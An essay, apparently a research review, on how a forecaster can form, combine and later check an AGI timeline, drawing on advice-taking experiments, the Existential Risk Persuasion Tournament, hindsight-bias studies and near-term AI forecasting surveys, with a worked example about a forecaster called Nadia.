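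Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own view but not for anyone else's. Anchoring on a first estimate can't easily explain the second experiment, where nobody made one. Pride also seems an unlikely explanation, since the students worked alone at a computer, on a subject nobody feels strongly about, and earned money for accuracy. Many AI forecasters explain their reasoning at length, so if Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel are right, people who read those explanations should discount the timelines less than they would a bare number from "advisor #26".

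### How far people move

Psychologists measure the effect of advice on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means copying it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give the formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses 150, hears another person's guess of 163 and settles on 155, they have moved 5 of the 13 points towards it, so the weight they gave it is 5 ÷ 13, or 0.38. The average weight in experiments is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3. It should be 0.5 for two equally good judges with unrelated errors, so people typically move about half as far as they should.

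Nadia's median was 2041 before she read Scott Alexander's forecast, which had a median of 2034, and about 2038 afterwards. If his had been the only forecast she read, she would have given it a weight of 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, which is higher than was typical in these experiments. But if her typical error is three times as large as an expert's, the best weight is about 0.9, and she should have moved further, to about 2035.

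### What happens when you ask a friend

One drawback of estimating first arises only in conversation, where your estimate can influence the other person's. Suppose Nadia has a friend who works in machine learning and would say 2033 if she simply asked for a date. Instead she asks, "I got 2041, does that sound right?" and the friend says 2037, an answer that partly reflects Nadia's own estimate.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who ask for advice about a number reveal their own thinking between 20% and 50% of the time. In five studies with 6,981 participants, people did this more when they wanted to make a good impression and less when they were trying not to influence the adviser. Revealing a number did help them make a good impression, but it also made averaging the two estimates less useful, because the adviser's estimate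 then contained some of the same error as theirs.

Thinking alone first seems to make this worse. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports two more studies, with 2,109 participants, in which people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to reveal their view when they asked for advice. It is natural to mention a curve you have just spent an hour on, so Nadia needs to avoid mentioning hers until her friend has answered.

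A different problem arises when the advice agrees with a forecaster. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, asked people for whole probability distributions as well as single best guesses, which makes their experiments closer to timeline forecasting than most. When a good adviser largely agreed with someone, the person's best guess barely changed, so it became barely more accurate, but their confidence rose significantly. Since people are usually overconfident already, agreement can leave them worse off.

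A person might start with a median of 2038 and a middle 80% range of 2029 to 2080, then narrow the range to 2031–2055 after learning that a forecaster they admire also says 2038. Their median is unchanged, but they now give much less probability to dates far from it. Narrowing the range makes sense only if the forecaster had separate evidence.

### Four months of argument

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included questions about AI. According to the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first forecast alone and were encouraged to write down their reasons. They then discussed their forecasts in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

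Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither superforecasters nor experts had materially changed the other group's views. The superforecasters gave a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the experts gave 3%.

Several participants blamed the format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by the time they came. The same participant had worked with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wished for calls instead of comment threads. A reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

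Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who thought the tournament's arguments were spread over too many questions. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 questions, which left little time for the ones he considered central, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI would ever understand causality. McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the person came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that they had other, similar doubts which they never got round to mentioning.

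A better format didn't produce agreement either. In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people with much more extreme views. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject and understood one another's arguments by the end. Their forecasts still hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer, and expected even the best one to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

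The two groups' points of agreement are the most interesting result for a timeline. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a disaster in the next thousand years, counting some disasters less severe than extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

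The tournament doesn't show that writing a forecast down makes people stubborn, because everyone forecast alone first and there was no comparison group that read other forecasts first. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this was easier on questions about the distant future because nobody would be around to embarrass them. They point out that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones.

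### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
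| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the superforecasters had moved halfway towards the experts on these four questions, they would have given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 17%. That would have been better than their original forecasts, but still poor.

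It is less clear that the superforecasters should have known to change their forecasts, since the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The superforecasters also didn't doubt every new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50, so the superforecasters' more cautious forecast was closer.

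Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy, which the debate had not done, and it didn't require them to persuade each other. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its top sixth. But it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended current trends, and it couldn't remove the pessimism about AI that both groups shared.

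The institute also found no link between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risk, so readers can't use the scores to decide whose timeline to copy. One of the next tests is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Both figures look low now that Shane Legg gives minimal AGI better than even odds of arriving before 2028.

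The format of an answer can anchor an estimate even when the forecaster works alone. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who gave extinction risk as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. The percentage scale may have drawn people towards numbers between 1 and 99. One of the institute's employees was surprised by the size of the effect, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters. Most probabilities in a timeline are large enough to avoid this problem. For small ones, such as the chance of AGI in the next few months, it is worth writing the number both ways to check whether it still looks right.

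### Asking an AI model

Nadia could also ask a language model when AGI will arrive. She may see an AI answer without asking for one, since search engines often put an AI summary above their results. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, people said they didn't know 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it on the screen. Paying people for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7%, but it also made them more willing to overrule the AI, and their answers improved.

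A good reason to draw a first curve before seeing an AI's answer is that people may discover they have no idea when transformative AI will arrive. They can then draw a very wide curve, which honestly reflects their uncertainty. If they have already read a fluent paragraph predicting "the early 2030s", they may never realize how uncertain they were.

People seem willing to take an AI's advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and revised. By the usual measure, they gave a weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert, both well above the 0.2 to 0.3 typical of older experiments. Since they gave the human expert about as much weight, the high figures may reflect the task or the apparent quality of the advice more than any special trust in machines. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people also responded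 in much the same way to advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI.

In that paper's own experiment, the participants' judgements correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.23). That is promising, because a second opinion is most useful when its errors differ from yours. I expect less benefit on AI timelines. A language model has learned from the same published forecasts that Nadia is about to read, so its date is probably a summary of them rather than a separate opinion.

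None of these experiments compares asking an AI first with estimating first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a standard design in this research, in which people always make a prediction, then read the AI's advice, then decide. Researchers could quite easily run the missing comparison by giving half the participants the AI's answer at the start. Until they do, the results with human advisers are the best guide. Nadia should also ask her question in a new conversation without mentioning 2041. Reif and colleagues studied people, and a chatbot might not be pulled towards her number in the same way, but she loses nothing by leaving it out.

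### Choosing the rule in advance

Most of these experiments differ from AGI forecasting in both the question and the advice. Participants estimated a single number that could be checked, such as the calories in an orange, and their advisers were mostly strangers who gave no reasons and knew about as much as they did. Someone writing an AI timeline estimates a probability curve that nobody can check for years, and can consult forecasters who know far more than most of their readers.

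Some of these results should still apply to AGI forecasts. People are pulled towards numbers they have seen when they are unsure of the answer, and the date of AGI is very uncertain. Koehler and Beauregard cite earlier research in which neither warnings nor payments for accuracy eliminated this effect. The tendency to favour your own opinion probably applies too, and it harms accuracy more when you are a newcomer among experts than when you are a student among other students.

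The plain average of six calorie guesses was about 40% more accurate than a single guess, because the guessers hadn't consulted each other. AI forecasters constantly read each other's work, so averaging six of their forecasts will improve accuracy much less.

A procedure that fits all of these results would go like this:

1. Draw the first curve alone, then date it and save it.
2. Before looking at any forecasts, write down whose you will use and how much weight each will get.
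3. Collect them all at once. Ask anyone you consult for their date before telling them yours.
4. Calculate the weighted average for each year on the curve.
5. Read the forecasters' reasons. Change the result only for a reason you can write down, and keep the calculated version next to the changed one.

Nadia has already read the forecasts, so she can't do this properly until her next timeline, but she can see what difference it would have made. Suppose she had decided to give her own curve 10% of the weight and Alexander's 90%. His figures imply about 55% by the end of 2036, and hers was 40%, so the rule gives 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 55 = 53.5%. She wrote 45%, though she had felt that she was deferring a lot.

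She has to choose both the forecasters and the weights in advance. Her three ways of averaging the forecasts of late 2026 gave very different answers. If she picks a method after seeing those answers, she will probably pick the one closest to her own view, so her opinion will count for far more than its official 10% weight.

Averaging whole curves also guards against false confidence from agreement. If Nadia and a forecaster have equally wide curves, the average is just as wide when their medians match and wider when they differ. The average will be too cautious if the two people have separate evidence, but with AI forecasts that mistake is less likely than overconfidence.

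The order of estimating and reading matters much less for accuracy once there is a rule for weighting the forecasts. Suppose Nadia had read an extreme forecast first and it had made her own median ten years earlier. If her median got 10% of the weight, the final median would shift by only about a year. The order matters much more for someone who combines the numbers by feel, as she did. It also matters to anyone who wants to know what they themselves think.

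Nobody has tested the five steps together. The last step is the weakest, because a person can always find a reason to move back towards their first answer. But a rule with no exceptions would be worse, because Nadia might discover that one of her forecasters was predicting when AI will match a typical worker and another when it will beat every expert. No weights chosen in advance could have corrected for that difference.

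## Does the practice improve later forecasts?

Nadia will probably draw another timeline in a year or two. People who recommend repeating the exercise hope that a written record will stop her from misremembering what she thought, that scoring her predictions will improve her calibration, and that comparing her estimates with other people's will improve her next unaided estimate. Experiments give some support to each hope, but that support comes mostly from tasks with far more feedback than an AI timeline offers.

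### What a saved page prevents

In the classic experiment on misremembered forecasts, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. One possible outcome was that Nixon would meet Mao at least once. Two weeks to several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates.

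If they believed an event had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. According to the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had given an outcome 30% typically remembered about 65% if they thought it had happened, and about 26% if they thought it hadn't.

Writing the number down did little to keep their memories accurate. Another 64 students, who had made no predictions, tried to say what they would have predicted before the trips, and they showed much the same bias. Nadia's saved page will therefore help her only if she rereads it.

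Misremembering also hides the surprises that people could learn from. As far as the students knew, 10% of the outcomes they had originally called impossible happened, but hardly any of the outcomes they *remembered* giving less than 30% did. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event 30%, remembers saying 50%, and resolves to be ready for 50% events in future, which leaves them unprepared for the next event they give 30%.

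A saved forecast can't correct the rest of hindsight bias. According to *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), people also come to believe that the event was objectively likely and that they could have predicted it. Suppose AI passes Nadia's test in 2030. She can read that she gave this only a 20% chance by the end of 2031, and still feel that it was bound to happen and that she would have seen this if she had thought for another hour.

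Nadia's written reasons may help more with this than her numbers. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* found that learning an outcome changed which facts people considered relevant, and that they were largely unaware of the change. If AI can do every kind of computer work in 2030, Nadia's worry that the last few kinds would be much harder will look silly, but she will be able to read in her own words that it was one of her main reasons in 2026.

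### An hour of training

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast comes from the Good Judgment Project. Each year from 2011 to 2015, it gave volunteers 100 to 150 questions of interest to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability, which taught them to look for comparable past cases, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

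*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a forecasting course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. An 11% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18. That is a good result for such a short course, and the effect appeared in all four years of the study.

This effect came from training rather than feedback, because both groups could see their scores and rankings. Experience alone had much less effect, and volunteers who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

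*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that people who revised their forecasts more often scored better. Accurate forecasters also spent longer thinking, and the best of them regarded forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice. But nobody assigned them to practise, so they may have scored better because they were keener or more able. The scoring also rewards revision directly, because it counts a person's forecast for every day a question is open. Someone who updates as the news makes the answer obvious scores better, even if their first forecasts never improve.

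Chang and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which feedback did improve calibration, but a person needs a lot of it. Suppose the things Nadia calls 80% likely happen only 65% of the time. Of ten such predictions, six or seven would come true instead of eight, and she could easily put that down to bad luck. She would need about 30 predictions before the shortfall was twice as large as the usual chance variation. Her timeline will give her feedback on only one event, for which her median date is 2041.

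### Questions with earlier answers

Nadia can get feedback sooner by making predictions about the next year or two. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, published a quiz for this purpose in *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024). It has about 30 questions on what will be true in 2027 and 2030. People answer half of them with a probability and the rest with a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. Carlini offered to email people their answers every January from 2026 to 2030.

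He wanted predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as "An AI system will never beat a human at Go", rather than ones that no evidence could refute, such as "AIs can never reason". Loose wording causes problems even for people who grade themselves conscientiously. The yearly State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and scored this as correct because one model led one ranking for web development.

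*Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) published people's forecasts before any could be graded, but many were already certain to be wrong. One question asked people for a range they were 90% sure would contain the share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. No possible result fell inside more than half of the ranges, so at least half of the people had to be wrong, though anyone could have made sure of being right by answering "0 to 100%". Some people's upper limit was below the level AI had probably already reached when they took the quiz, which they could have looked up.

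The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 that does have scores. It drew 421 people, mostly through the site's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened:

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
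| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 66%, later corrected to 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |
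| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On average, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. These people did far better than Carlini's readers. But well under half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did were probably more careful than the rest. Everyone also forecast the same seven outcomes, so this is a test on only seven questions, however many people took part.

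The error on the revenue question is the most instructive because its cause is fairly easy to trace. The survey gave people an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many then assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the larger mistake was underestimating growth.

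Turning a mistake like this into a general rule, such as "always raise forecasts of AI's economic effects", can make later forecasts worse. An older analysis of Metaculus forecasts, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters in one tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Anyone who responded by lowering their economic forecasts would have done even worse on revenue in 2025.

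AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a second survey, which closed in January 2026. Most of its questions won't have answers until the end of 2026. Comparing the forecasts of people who took part in both years could show whether they improved, although those who return are likely to be the ones who enjoyed the first survey.

### Should an error move the long-range curve?

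In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions for the year, five that she thought about 80% likely and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her verdict on each in August. By the middle of that month, AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had thought likely. It had probably also made a saleable visual novel, and had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, which she had given 20%. No AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure whether one could manage a child's birthday party.

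Cotra judged that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she couldn't have inferred this from the count alone. Her ten probabilities add up to five expected successes, and about four predictions had come true with four and a half months to go. A final total of six would be one more than expected, but chance would typically shift the total by 1.3 even if the predictions were unrelated.

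She didn't think the faster pace should automatically raise her probabilities for much bigger changes, because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her forecast of AI's software skills is more closely connected to AGI timelines. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she had expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. That forecast was a little above the existing trend, but it soon looked too low. Some timeline models use this kind of measurement as an input, so a person who relies on one of them has to change their dates.

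Lifland and Kokotajlo treat the pace of events as a way to forecast AGI. They estimate that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If it stayed at that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months after its start would happen after about 37 months (24 ÷ 0.65). This makes some sense for a scenario in which each step leads to the next, but it assumes that later steps will be delayed in the same proportion.

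The 2025 survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project remarked that the world would therefore "naively" seem to be on track for 2030. But those who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well, so accuracy on benchmarks is not evidence for 2030 over later dates.

For each prediction, then, Nadia should ask how much more likely the result was if AI is going to pass her test by 2031 than if it isn't. Suppose she makes four predictions for the end of 2027 and scores them in January 2028, with these invented results:

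| Prediction | Her probability | Chance if AI passes her test by 2031 | Chance if it doesn't | Result | Brier penalty | Multiply odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI orders her pharmacy's stock for a month without correction | 40% | 70% | 32.5% | Yes | 0.36 | 2.15 |
| AI organises a 100-guest wedding from start to finish | 30% | 46% | 26% | No | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic doubles in 2027 | 50% | 58% | 48% | Yes | 0.25 | 1.21 |
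| Her hospital lets AI approve prescriptions alone | 10% | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 1 |

In 2026 she wrote that success at stock ordering would raise her probability for 2031 from 20% to 35%, and the 70% and 32.5% in the first row follow from that. The last column is the ratio of the two chances of the result she got. For stock ordering, it is 70 ÷ 32.5. For the wedding, which AI failed to organise, it is 54 ÷ 74.

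Her average penalty is 0.18. Someone perfectly calibrated who gave these four probabilities should expect about 0.20, so her score is no reason to think she is a bad forecaster. Her curve should still move. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25, and multiplying those odds by 2.15, 0.73 and 1.21 gives about 0.47, or a 32% chance by the end of 2031.

The multiplication treats each result as separate evidence, but one very good new model might have produced both the successful stock ordering and the revenue. Leaving the revenue out gives 28%, and Nadia could reasonably settle on 30%. If her yearly chances after 2031 stay the same, her figure for 2036 rises from 40% to about 48%.

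If the hospital had let AI approve prescriptions, that would have been by far her worst miss, with a penalty of 0.81. But by her own numbers it shouldn't have moved her curve, because she had thought the decision would depend on the law and the hospital's insurers rather than on what AI could do. The miss would be a good reason to re-examine that assumption before making next year's predictions.

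### Learning from other people's answers

Psychologists who study advice usually measure whether it improves a person's answer to the current question. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examines whether advice improves their first answer to the next question, before they see any advice on it.

In the first of three experiments, Schultze and colleagues analysed the results of 189 students who estimated the flying distances between 30 pairs of European capitals. The students answered ten questions alone. For the other 20, some gave an estimate, saw one from an earlier participant, and could then revise their own. The advice came either from the same person each time or from a new person each time. The other students never saw any advice. Nobody learned the true distances.

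In the second experiment, 132 students guessed the weights of objects in the room, such as a hammer and an umbrella, without touching them. Each student received advice from the best, the middle or the worst performer in an earlier test, and knew which. In the third, 160 students guessed distances, as in the first experiment, with advice from either the best or the worst of 76 people.

| Task | Advice | Average error of first estimates |
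|---|---|---|
| Distances | None | 65% in practice, 70% later |
| | Same adviser each time | 60% in practice, 49% later |
| | New adviser each time | 66% in practice, 46% later |
| Weights | None | 199% |
| | Worst adviser | 235% |
| | Middle adviser | 120% |
| | Best adviser | 84% |
| Distances | Worst adviser | 61% in practice, 66% later |
| | Best adviser | 62% in practice, 34% later |

Reasonably good advice made people's later first estimates considerably better. The worst advisers didn't help, and the small harm shown in the table could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, half of the students didn't know how their adviser had ranked, but this made no clear difference to how much they learned. Students could often tell good advice from bad without being told.

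Most of the benefit of advice came from this learning. In the first experiment, the average error of final answers was 28 percentage points lower for people who received advice than for people who didn't. Only about 5 of those points came from moving towards the advice on the question at hand. The rest of the improvement was already present in their first estimates.

The effect was less widespread than the averages make it look. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who received advice improved after the practice questions, but so did 55% of those who received none. A few people in these experiments made enormous errors, and the advisers were better than the students mainly because none of them made errors that large. Much of what people learned was probably to stop giving absurd answers. Schultze and colleagues think people picked up the right general scale, so that someone who usually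 overestimated distances began to give shorter estimates. Participants got little better at judging which of two distances was longer.

This could well help with near-term AI questions. Someone who keeps guessing lower benchmark scores than good forecasters do can start to guess higher without waiting a year for the results. It is less promising for forecasting when AGI will arrive. A student knows enough to ignore an adviser who says London is 30,000 kilometres from Rome, but nobody can rule out a forecast of 2029 or 2060 in the same way. Schultze and colleagues warn that on very difficult tasks people may fail to recognise weak advisers and learn the wrong scale from them. They call for tests on forecasting, and they don't know how long the improvement lasts.

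If Nadia does learn from other forecasters, the first curve she draws next time will be less independent of theirs. Even if she draws it without looking at other forecasts, it will reflect the sense of scale she got from reading Alexander and Ord, along with any error they share. The new curve may be more accurate than her old one and still add less to an average with theirs.

### A trial of the exercise itself

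None of these experiments tested a timeline exercise against people's later accuracy. A trial could do so with four groups of newcomers to AI forecasting, assigned at random, who all spend the same number of hours on the subject:

1. People in the first group read about AI, including other people's forecasts, and draw no timeline.
2. Those in the second draw a timeline, write down their reasons, and reread the page every three months.
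3. The third group does the same and also receives scores on its near-term predictions.
4. The fourth also sees good forecasters' answers after giving its own.

Everyone would answer the same 40 near-term questions in the first six months. In the next six months they would answer 40 new questions without any help, and the researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores on the new questions. The difference between the first two groups would show what the timeline adds to ordinary reading. Comparing the second group with the third, and the third with the fourth, would separate the effect of scores from the effect of other people's answers.

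The trial would have to be fairly large. In its two weaker years, the Good Judgment Project's training improved accuracy by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 175 people to finish in each of the four groups, or 700 altogether. If half dropped out, as half the experts did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the trial would have to start with 1,400.

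The choice of questions would matter even more. If most of them depended on one trend, as Todd's did, an exercise that only made people bolder could appear to make them better forecasters. The trial should therefore include many questions on which bold forecasts are often wrong, such as those about employment, new laws and whether AI can organise a wedding. It should also run for at least two years, in case one year is unusual.

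The Forecasting Research Institute may be in the best position to test whether drawing a timeline improves later forecasts, because its panel already answers near-term and long-range questions together. In spring 2026 the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The public has the most room to improve, so the institute could start by asking a random half of that group to draw a timeline before the next survey.
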